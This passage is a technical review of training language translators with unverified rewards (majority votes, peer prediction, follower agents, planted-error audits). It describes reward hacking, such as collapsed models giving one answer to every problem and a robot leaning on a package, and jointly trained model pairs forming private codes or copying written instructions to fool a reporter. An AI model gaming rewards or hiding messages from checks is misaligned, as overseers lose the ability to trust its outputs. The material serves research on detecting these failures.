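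When the majority translation is wrong, the rewards based on it are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong majority. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to show which answer is most common. Taking more samples helps only with the second problem. If the model's most common translation is wrong, 64 samples will produce a wrong majority more reliably than eight.

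### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

Even a completely wrong set of rewards for one goal may do little harm if the errors on other goals push the model in different directions. Reinforcement learning adds up the updates from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

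They measured the cosine between the update under majority-vote rewards and the update under correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the majority-vote update points away from the correct one. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

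Wilson and colleagues then reversed some of the correct rewards for one model, selecting them either at random or by a rule that picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Rewards reversed | Cosine, reversed at random | Cosine, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates slightly above 1 come from sampling error. Wilson and colleagues also derive a formula for the part of the update that points in a wrong direction. As the batch grows, its size relative to the correct update approaches

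ε · (*s*ₑ / *s*₉) · √(*ρ*ₑ / *ρ*₉)

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, *s*ₑ is the typical size of the errors those labels cause, and *ρ*ₑ is how closely the errors align across problems. The quantities *s*₉ and *ρ*₉ measure the same things for the correct updates. If the errors have no shared direction, *ρ*ₑ is 0 and the misdirected part vanishes, however many labels are wrong.

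A translator that drops exceptions makes the same kind of mistake on every goal that has an exception, so its errors are probably correlated across those goals. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many problems share a misconception. They measured errors only on mathematics problems, and those errors were specific to each problem.

Correct rewards still gave better results over a whole run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes, and to 84.5% with correct rewards.

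### When training collapses

Longer training on votes often harms accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy over hundreds of training steps. DAPO is a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, harder on average than those in MATH.

| Study | Model and training problems | Result |
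|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 12,000 from MATH | Peak matches training on correct answers; collapse after more than two passes through the data |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of DAPO | Peak at 400 to 600 steps, then decline |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 or 128 from DAPO | Stable for all 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 512 or more from DAPO | Collapse within 600 steps |
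| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, all of DAPO, most stable settings | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |

In a collapse, the reward climbs toward its maximum while accuracy falls. After Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, it wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns full reward because identical answers always form a majority. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel.

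Part of the explanation is that training on each vote makes the winning answer more likely to win the next one. In He and colleagues' analysis, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and a real update moves the odds part of the way. If each round doubled the odds, the wrong translation that won five votes to three would make up 93% of the model's answers after three rounds. They also prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share, the model eventually gives that answer every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle for a popular wrong answer.

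This doesn't explain why different problems end up with the same answer, or why larger training sets are more dangerous. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models each problem as having its own parameter plus one that all problems share, such as a bias toward a particular number. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. More problems therefore settle on their own answers more slowly, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

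*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

problems. Here λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, and *G* is larger when the model is less confident at the start. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

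Ding's account is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel within a step. Over nine steps, they found that errors accumulated slightly faster than they would with no shared direction, a difference that could matter over hundreds of steps.

The starting model also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout training for a small Qwen model that had first received supervised training on reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training, collapsed by step 40. Supervised training beforehand may therefore delay collapse in a translator too.

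Shafayat and colleagues found two practical remedies. A labeled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to identify when to stop training. Training on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy about matched that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers. But selecting goals on which the translations already agree would also keep those where they share the same mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

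### Paying for informative agreement

A reward for matching others is highest when everyone gives the same answer to everything. Peer prediction, an idea from economics, instead rewards agreement beyond what would occur anyway. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published one such mechanism in 2013. Here, two translators choose between two readings of each of many goals. Reading A is a guard for each alarm, and reading B is one guard for all alarms. To set the reward for one goal, the builder checks whether the translators' answers to it match, and whether the first translator's answer to a second goal matches the other's answer to a third.

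| | Answers to different goals match | Answers to different goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same goal match | 0 | +1 |
| Answers to the same goal differ | −1 | 0 |

Suppose each reading is correct for half of the goals, and each translator is right 80% of the time with independent mistakes. Honest answers to the same goal match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and answers to different goals match half the time, so the average payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

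| What the translators do | Match on the same goal | Match on different goals | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always choose A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both swap A and B | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Only one swaps A and B | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both choose A if the goal has an even number of letters | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

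Always choosing A would earn the maximum under a simple matching reward, but here it earns nothing, because the answers match just as often on different goals. Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem states that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that neither translator can gain by changing its behavior alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more. It relies on several assumptions:

- The goals are independent draws from the same mix.
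- Each translator uses the same strategy for every goal.
- Each translator is right more often than wrong.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, the translators' mistakes are independent.
- A translator knows nothing about a goal except its own imperfect reading of it.

Swapping A and B in both translators' answers leaves every match unchanged, so it gets the same reward as honest answers, just as a consistent relabelling passes a round-trip check. Answers based on counting letters get an even higher reward. The theorem's last assumption rules out letter counting, but language models receive the whole sentence as input and can coordinate their answers on any feature of it.

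Shared mistakes also increase the payment. If both translators make the same mistake on 15% of goals, as in the earlier example, their answers to the same goal match 91% of the time. The average payment rises from 0.18 to 0.41, although each translator is still right only 80% of the time.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer. Another participant earns a score based on how much its own answer improves that prediction. The scores are used to rank responses for evaluation or training. The paper presents the method as resistant to deception by strong models, even under weak supervision.

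Rewarding informativeness can still favor shared mistakes if several translators train together. Suppose the score is the increase in the base-2 logarithm of the expert's probability for the peer's answer. If both translators give a correct answer that the expert already expected, this probability might rise from 0.90 to 0.98, a score of about 0.12 bits. If both make the same unexpected mistake, it might rise from 0.05 to 0.60, a score of about 3.6 bits. Freezing the peer, like freezing a back-translator, would prevent new shared mistakes but would not remove existing ones.

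### Making opinions more independent

Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection, two models were 6.6 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more likely if they had the same architecture. A typical pair with different companies and architectures still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. For one pair, from Google and the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

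A builder can measure how similar models are on questions with known answers and choose models that make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by training larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so dissimilarity seems to help, but much less than it first appeared to.

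The same applies when choosing a judge to compare translations. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

Stating the same task in different forms may not remove shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three different languages, and the resulting programs still had 21 related faults. In another project they describe, a mathematical comparison of two independent specifications exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. These results favor having translators interpret the original goal separately over writing several formal versions of one interpretation.

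The evidence on using a frozen model to cast the votes is mixed. Freezing the voter prevents the translator from changing its own labels during training, and Shafayat and colleagues found that it made training more stable without lowering performance. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels were nearly as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the correct update. They recommend voting with the current model on fresh, varied problems so that errors cancel. Results from He and colleagues favor small training sets, because training on larger ones collapsed. A builder could combine these last two approaches by using varied goals in short training runs, but neither study tested this.

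A translator that works differently may be more independent. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that changing the neural network's architecture may not be enough. Clark and Katz's hand-built grammar is a bigger change and would not share a language model's tendency to drop exceptions, but it leaves ambiguous sentences unresolved. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for causes that could make several components fail together, then change the design to remove those causes. A builder could similarly list the mistakes that translators tend to share and add a checker for each.

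## Giving the translation to another agent and watching what it does

Votes and peer prediction compare translations with one another, so a mistake that all the translators share costs them nothing. Wentworth's second suggestion uses evidence from outside the texts: give the Korean translation to another Korean speaker and see what that person does. As a training loop, it works like this:

1. The forward translator writes several translations of a goal.
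2. A separate agent, called the follower here, receives one translation without the original goal and acts on it.
3. A judge compares what happened with the original goal.
4. The judge's score becomes the reward for that translation.

The experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA description was a test of this kind. The behavior observed was Claude's next line of verse.

A judge can test a translation without being able to read the target language. Someone who knows no Klingon can hand a Klingon speaker the translation of "turn left" and watch which way they turn. This exposes a translator that always swaps "left" and "right", if the speaker learned Klingon independently of the translator. If the two train together, they can develop a private code in which the swapped words still produce the correct turn.

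### Who judges the outcome

| Judge | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A program that inspects the result | A checker for each goal | The checker is itself a translation of the goal |
| A comparison with known correct behavior | A route or demonstration for each goal | New goals have none |
| A vision-language model, which interprets images and text | A video and the original goal | It may overlook faults |
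| A person | Time to watch | It is slow, and a faked video can fool people |

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) used the first kind. Its method turned ten English goals about pool, such as potting the green ball in the top-right pocket, into programs that score a shot. An optimizer then searched for the highest-scoring shot, and hand-written code for each goal checked whether the shot achieved it. Writing ten checkers is practical, but a training set with thousands of different goals might need thousands of checkers.

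### Acting and reporting

A reader of Wentworth's essay proposed a version in which the person doesn't have to watch. The person gives instructions to an AI in a game world, the AI acts, and a second AI watches the game and writes a report. If the report is close enough to the instructions, both AIs earn reward.

This is also a round trip, but it passes through behavior, and the same reader expected it to go wrong. The first AI could write the instructions somewhere in the game world, and the second could copy them into its report. "Every alarm must bring a guard" would then come back word for word even if no guard had moved.

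A competent reporter trained separately would be harder to exploit. It would report that the player had written words on a wall, and the person would see that they hadn't asked for this. Joint training removes that protection, because the pair gets more reward if the reporter presents the writing as a description of events. A builder could also show the reporter only the positions of the guards and alarms, though the first AI might then use them to spell out a message.

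An early navigation system paired an actor with a describer in a way that avoids most of this risk. Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a follower to turn English directions into a route through images of real buildings, and a speaker to describe routes in English. Both learned from routes that people had described. Given new directions *d*, the follower proposed up to 40 routes, and the system chose the route *r* with the highest value of

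*P*ₛ(*d* | *r*)^λ · *P*բ(*r* | *d*)^(1−λ)

The first probability is that the speaker would give those directions for route *r*, and the second is that the follower would take that route. Fried and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so the choice depended almost entirely on the speaker. In effect, they applied dual learning's likelihood comparer to behavior.

In unfamiliar buildings, one version of the follower reached the goal 30.5% of the time when it ranked the candidate routes itself and 39.3% when the speaker helped rank them. On the final test, the full system reached the goal 53.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for people. The follower could only move between fixed viewpoints, so it had no way to write out the directions, and the speaker was not rewarded for approving its routes.

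### Scoring directions by where they lead

The same pair can work in the opposite order, with the route as the source and the English directions as the target, which is closer to Wentworth's suggestion. If a follower that reads only the directions ends up on the original route, the directions were probably good. *FOAM* (Dou and Peng, 2022) used this kind of feedback to keep updating the speaker, based on how well the follower performed on labeled data.

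Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, used a navigator to filter machine-written directions. They trained the next speaker (the model that writes directions) only on those that had led the navigator perfectly along the original route. To compare this filter with others, they generated directions for 783 routes, kept the 400 that each filter scored highest, and measured their similarity to human-written directions using SPICE, which measures agreement about objects and relations, and SPICE-D, which also takes account of direction words such as "left".

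| Filter | SPICE | SPICE-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 28.4 |
| Similarity between the text and the images | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| Rating by a vision-language model | 23.6 | 28.2 |
| Closeness of the navigator's path to the original | 25.4 | 30.6 |

The vision-language model, a judge that reads both sides, did no better by these measures than using no filter, though it was a small model from 2024 and a current one might do better. The navigator and speaker could have developed a private code, since they trained on each other's output for three rounds. But human-written directions remained part of the training, and the speaker's directions became more like them.

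Zhao, Wang and Li (2025), in *LaF-GRPO*, put a simulated follower into GRPO. Their translator writes walking directions for people with visual impairments. The follower is a language model that receives only the text and states which way it would walk, how far, and whether the text warned it of a hazard. Its part of the reward is

*r* = *w*₁ · [same direction] + *w*₂ · [same distance] + *w*₃ · [same warning]

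Each bracket is 1 if the answer matches the one for a reference instruction and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1, and direction and distance together count for more than the warning. If the weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an instruction that sent someone left instead of right would still score 0.6.

The full reward also scored the directions on the required format and on METEOR, a measure of overlap with reference directions. Adding training on this reward to supervised training raised the larger model's METEOR score from 0.526 to 0.535 in unfamiliar towns, while BLEU fell from 9.7 to 9.0. Those scores are weak evidence that people would find their way better. *VTInstructor* (2026), a later system for writing navigation directions, left out the follower because of its "prohibitive cost" and rewarded only text overlap. It suggests adding occasional success or failure signals from a small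 frozen follower.

### Followers who succeed despite the directions

A resourceful follower can hide a bad translation by working out what the writer must have meant. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) measured this in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*. In their study, 37 people made 11,886 attempts to follow directions through virtual buildings, and some of the directions contained deliberate errors. The table covers one set of 340 routes.

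| Directions | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.1% |
| Same, with steps removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| Same, with direction words such as "left" and "right" swapped | 58.9% |
| Same, with objects or places swapped | 51.3% |
| Written by Fried and colleagues' speaker | 42.3% |

Suppose a builder tries a correct version and a direction-swapped version of the same instruction once each. At these rates, if the attempts are independent, the correct version earns the higher reward 31% of the time, the wrong version 15% of the time, and they tie the other 54%. Training would favor the correct version on average, but the signal is noisy.

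The errors did make the task harder for people. With swapped directions, they took 61 seconds on average instead of 54 and rated the instructions 3.67 out of 5 instead of 4.25. A builder could therefore reward the learner for how easily people follow its instructions, as well as for whether they succeed.

Automatic followers are cheaper than human ones, but Zhao and colleagues found that their success only weakly predicted human success. For individual instructions, the rank correlation between the average score of three navigation agents and human success was between 0.20 and 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about zero for BLEU. An agent of that design reached the goal in about 45% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings, while Wang and colleagues' navigator reached it in 84%, so a newer follower may predict human success better.

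### When the target is a reward function

A follower can act on directions immediately, but if it is given a reward function, it must first train on it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system built on GPT-5 that writes several reward programs for an English instruction, trains a policy on each in simulation, examines videos of the results, and revises the best program. RDA searches for a good reward for one instruction at a time instead of training a translator, but it does select rewards by the behavior they produce.

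One instruction was for a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. An early policy had a 100% success rate, but it moved the package by leaning on it with the robot's torso. GPT-4.1, which rated videos against the instruction, gave it only 0.30 out of 1. RDA then changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands touched it. After further revisions, the rating reached 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system whose language model receives only numerical statistics about training, scored 0.28, and its robot threw the package.

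Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's average rating was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, although RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's. RDA's ratings may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 examined the videos during the search, GPT-4.1 rated them afterwards, and two models from the same company may miss the same faults.

Poor behavior doesn't prove that the reward was wrong. On twelve tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. That reward translates the success test exactly, but the policies succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 90% for policies trained on RDA's rewards. A robot that almost never succeeds by chance gets almost no reward to learn from. A translator trained on these outcomes would learn to write rewards that are easy to learn from, which may not be the most faithful ones.

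Training the follower also takes a lot of computation. For each humanoid instruction, RDA trained eight policies in each of five rounds. Each policy took 10 million simulation steps, for a total of 400 million. One pass of GRPO over 1,000 instructions, with eight rewards for each, would require training 8,000 such policies. *ROOT* (2026), another system that searches for rewards, also trains every candidate policy from scratch. It evaluates the behavior by criteria that its designers defined in terms of the simulation's state, separately from the English descriptions.

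EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), avoids collecting experience in the environment. A language model reads the English description and supplies the preferences that determine the reward. The resulting rewards matched the intended ones better than rewards from direct prompting in nearly all settings, but the method needed many more calls to the language model. EARS saves the work of collecting experience but gives up the evidence from behavior, so the result again depends on a model's reading of the English.

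### When the target is temporal logic

A follower doesn't need training to act on a formula, because a planner can compute what to do. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. Written in linear temporal logic, the instruction becomes

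◇ street_5 ∧ □ ¬parking_lot_2

which means that the robot is at street 5 at some time and is never at parking lot 2. A controller computed from the formula satisfies it by construction. If the robot enters the parking lot anyway, the formula is wrong, or else the planner's model of the robot and its surroundings is. This makes a failure easier to trace than when a policy may simply have learned badly.

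In *LTLCodeGen*, Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues (2025) ran such a system on a real robot, translating spoken instructions into formulas and planning paths from them. But a path can satisfy the formula and still violate the instruction, so in *T3 Planner* (2025), a similar system, people familiar with formal methods check the translation itself. Schön and colleagues count a formula as correct only if it is equivalent to the intended one, which is a stricter test than good behavior on a few trips.

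Recorded behavior can replace a live follower. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) supplies two short traces (lists of what is true at each moment) for each instruction, one that obeys it and one that violates it. A program tests whether the translated formula accepts the first and rejects the second. For the best translator on a set of warehouse instructions, 71.4% of the formulas accepted the good trace, but only 46.2% both accepted the good trace and rejected the bad one. The share of correct formulas was also 46.2%.

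With only two traces, the share of translations that passed both tests equaled the true accuracy in eight of nine combinations of translator and instructions, and was within 0.7 points in the other. However, the translators mostly struggled to match phrases to the right objects, such as "long chair" to "bench", and a formula about the wrong object is easy to catch. The traces also came from templates written to fit the correct formulas. For a new goal, a person would have to supply the examples, though they could describe them in English without reading any logic.

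### Two rewards that pass the same tests

Behavior in a few situations can fit more than one goal. Suppose a translator turns Schön and colleagues' instruction into a reward function that gives the robot 10 points for reaching street 5 and subtracts 1 point for each block it travels. The robot also loses points for entering parking lot 2, 20 in the correct translation but only 2 in the wrong one. It takes the route with the higher total, or stays where it is for 0 points if that total is negative.

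| Situation | Blocks around the lot | Blocks through the lot | Correct reward: around / through | Wrong reward: around / through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 / −14 | 5 / 4 |
| Test 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 / −16 | 3 / 2 |
| Test 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 / −15 | 7 / 3 |
| Untested: a road is closed | 9 | 4 | 1 / −14 | 1 / 4 |

In all three tests, the robot goes around the lot under either reward, so both translations get the full score. When the road is closed, the wrong reward sends the robot through the lot, because it allows crossing when the detour is long, even though the robot should never cross.

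Any penalty greater than 1 passes these tests, but only a penalty greater than 9 keeps the robot out of the lot on every possible map. More tests with short detours would not help. A single test would separate penalties below 9 from larger ones if the only route were a one-block trip through the lot. The builder has to suspect that the translator might weaken "never" to include that test.

### Whether trial and error is enough

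Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much such tests can improve a translator. Wentworth argued that a 95% accurate translator needs a new source of ground truth to improve further. Shah answered that people get ground truth by trying things and seeing whether the AI did what they wanted. They could start with simple tasks that are quick to check, then allow faster work and harder tasks as they gained confidence. If something went wrong, they could unplug the system and start again.

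Shah thought that making the AI act slowly and reversibly would eliminate about 95% of the problems. The resulting system could then help design one that eliminates 99%, and so on. Shah didn't expect this to work on the first try, and accepted that it would make the AI less competitive at first.

Wentworth replied that the difficult mistranslations are those that usually produce the expected behavior but in rare cases produce something completely different. For example, asking an AI how it would express an idea itself and asking it how the user ought to express the idea would get very similar answers until everything went wrong. People would need to observe the rare cases to improve the translation, but they would have very few of them. Slowing the AI down enough for people to check its work would be a large sacrifice, and "reversible" is another human concept that someone has to translate.

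They also disagreed about whether progress would continue over many rounds. Wentworth thought that eliminating 95% of problems might provide less than 10% of the value, because so much depends on the rare cases. A system that is 95% right might help produce one that is 96% right, which might help produce one that is 96.5% right, without any of them ever handling the hardest cases. Shah agreed that most of the value usually lies in these cases but still expected progress to continue, and admitted having no good argument for that expectation. Wentworth considered the approach worth trying, but not worth betting on heavily without a reliable way to check whether it was working.

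Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a translation causes a serious mistake in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Even 11,886 tests, the number of attempts in the study of human followers, would miss it 30% of the time.

The experiments partly support both Shah and Wentworth. RDA corrected the leaning robot by trial and error, as Shah would expect, but that fault was visible on video. Wang and colleagues' navigator improved by 3.8 percentage points in the first round, then by 1.2 and 0.8. This resembles the shrinking gains Wentworth describes, though the navigator was already close to human performance and had little room to improve.

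Shah's approach doesn't require people to find every mistake before they use the AI, as long as they can notice and undo the first failure. If a robot drives through a parking lot once, people can give it a better reward function the next day. Wentworth's objection is stronger when the first failure would do permanent harm, or when nobody would recognize it as a failure.

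## Testing the check before and during training

Wentworth's requirement for a reliable way to check progress applies to any reward used in place of a verifier. A builder can at least measure how often the check passes wrong translations, and whether that rate rises as the translator learns.

Suppose 800 of a translator's 1,000 outputs are right, and the check passes 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows this starting point and two ways training could raise the pass rate to 90%.

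| | Before training | Translator learns errors that pass 70% of the time | Translator makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right translations | 800 | 800 | 909 |
| Right translations that pass | 760 | 760 | 864 |
| Wrong translations that pass | 80 | 140 | 36 |
| All translations that pass | 840 | 900 | 900 |
| Share of passing translations that are wrong | 9.5% | 15.6% | 4.0% |

The average reward rises from 0.84 to 0.90 whether the translator eliminates half of its errors or swaps them for errors that the check misses, so a builder who watches only the reward can't tell which happened.

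*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a check by Youden's *J*, the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. Here *J* is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 before training and 0.25 after the translator has learned errors that pass. In the paper's model, a check with a positive *J* mostly slows learning, while one with a negative *J* makes the translator worse. In its programming experiments, which added artificial noise to the rewards, the boundary fell at zero, as predicted. However, false passes did more damage than false rejections. With *J* at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

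An overall *J* can hide a serious fault. In the red-light example, translations that dropped the exception passed more often than correct ones, so *J* for that error is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, even if the check catches nearly every other error. A builder therefore needs a separate pass rate for each kind of error.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test starts with translations that people know to be right. The builder makes one change to each, such as removing a condition, reversing an implication or replacing "a guard for each alarm" with "one guard for all alarms". The builder then counts how many of the altered translations and how many of the originals pass the check.

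A small test can rule out only high pass rates. If none of 60 planted errors of one kind passes the check, the true pass rate could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 errors with no passes.

Planting errors automatically is hard because some of the changes don't make the text false. Denamganaï used a language model both to alter true statements about conversations and to confirm that the altered versions were wrong. When the model checked one statement at a time, it accepted a description of a time-travel adventure although the conversation was about "reality-shifting". When it had to choose between two true statements, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. Denamganaï therefore kept an altered statement only if the model chose the original in both orders. This removes bad test items, but it also removes errors that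 such a model would miss, so the test will overstate how well a similar judge detects errors.

A check may also reject planted errors for the wrong reason. One of Denamganaï's automatic readers ranked a true statement above an altered one 72% of the time. It still did so 70% of the time when it read an NLA description of a different conversation, so nearly all of its success came from how the statements were worded. Repeating the test with mismatched evidence gives a baseline to subtract. A back-translator that recovers the goal from an English theorem name needs a different control, such as replacing the name with a neutral one.

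The translator's own errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that passed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one, a bigger change than in the calculation above. The same verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Error rates measured on one model or level of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to those on another, and a builder should repeat the test on fresh outputs as training proceeds.

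Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether an audit before training can predict where false passes will occur. For each of 250 programming tasks, Zhang sampled 16 solutions from an untrained small model and counted the false passes, meaning solutions that passed the task's usual tests (about three) but failed a larger set of about a hundred. Zhang then trained the model by GRPO for 400 steps with the usual tests as the reward. The tasks where the audit found false passes were largely the tasks where training rewarded them, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang's review rules confirmed about 48% of the 2,821 false passes in the main experiment as wrong programs. Many of the rest may have been due to errors in the larger test set.

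Before training, a builder can do the same with goals by sampling several translations of each goal and having experts examine the ones that pass the check. This directs the experts to errors the translator actually makes, but it won't reveal errors the translator learns later.

### Flipping one claim at a time

A planted-error test shows whether the check accepts a wrong translation. With a continuous reward, a builder can also measure how much each detail contributes by changing a single claim and scoring the text again. If the score doesn't fall, training does not reward the learner for getting that detail right.

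Dingeto applied this test to a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the pairs that learn to describe activations and rebuild them. The descriptions scored 0.84 for similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then flipped 1,517 specific claims one by one, and counted a claim as mattering if flipping it lowered the score by more than a threshold.

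| Smallest drop that counts | Claims that mattered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to the descriptions and ranked them by score. This succeeded only 28% of the time in identifying a topic that the activation certainly contained, so the flip test probably misses some claims that matter.

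The edits can distort the result in the other direction. One model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. Its invalid edits mostly rewrote neighboring text along with the claim, which made about seven times as many claims appear to matter. Dingeto instead used Gemma-4-12B, which made valid edits 99% of the time. Covering the claim with neutral filler gave almost the same answers and needed no model to write the edits.

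Most of the score came from the general subject. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, but hiding its content words left only 4%. A probe could recover the subject from the activation about three times as accurately as it could recover specific facts. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation, so the verbalizer had to guess them, and wrong guesses barely lowered its score.

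When the goal is written in English, we know the source contains the detail being tested. So if changing "two tablets" to "ten tablets" in the translation barely changes the round-trip reward, either the back-translator or the comparer is at fault, and reading the back-translation shows which.

The flip test measures whether a claim affects the score, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Combining these two questions gives four cases.

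| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping it lowers the score | The reward supports a correct detail | The pair may have a private code |
| Flipping it does not lower the score | The reward does nothing to keep a correct detail | The reward does nothing to remove an error |

### Private codes in invented stories

Finding false claims that the reconstruction depends on requires knowing which claims are false. Dingeto arranged this by training small language models on templated stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the model's activation after the first three had appeared, so the activation could not contain the last two, and then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on these activations in the usual way.

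In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, later juggles, and finally finds a bead. The verbalizer's description scored 0.94, although it got only the name right.

| Claim in the description | Truth | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | True | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | False | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | False | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | False | 0.14 |
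| She finds a shell | False | 0.00 |

The word "paint" mattered most, even though the activation came from a point before the activity. The pair was using the word to carry other information. Private codes like this appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with a marketplace scenario. For the coded details, the share of claims that mattered was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

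Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent reader that had never seen the pair's descriptions. Coded wording had mattered 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but mattered only 8% to 23% of the time with the independent reader. True claims kept their influence, whereas a reader that was merely less capable would have made less use of those too. Another independent reader, trained on differently worded and ordered sentences, gave nearly the same results.

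The evidence from released NLAs is less clear. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of Qwen's and Gemma's NLAs and tested how well each pairing separated true statements from altered ones. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 percentage points, which suggests that the Gemma pair had some private conventions. But this advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true statements, and he doesn't explain why.

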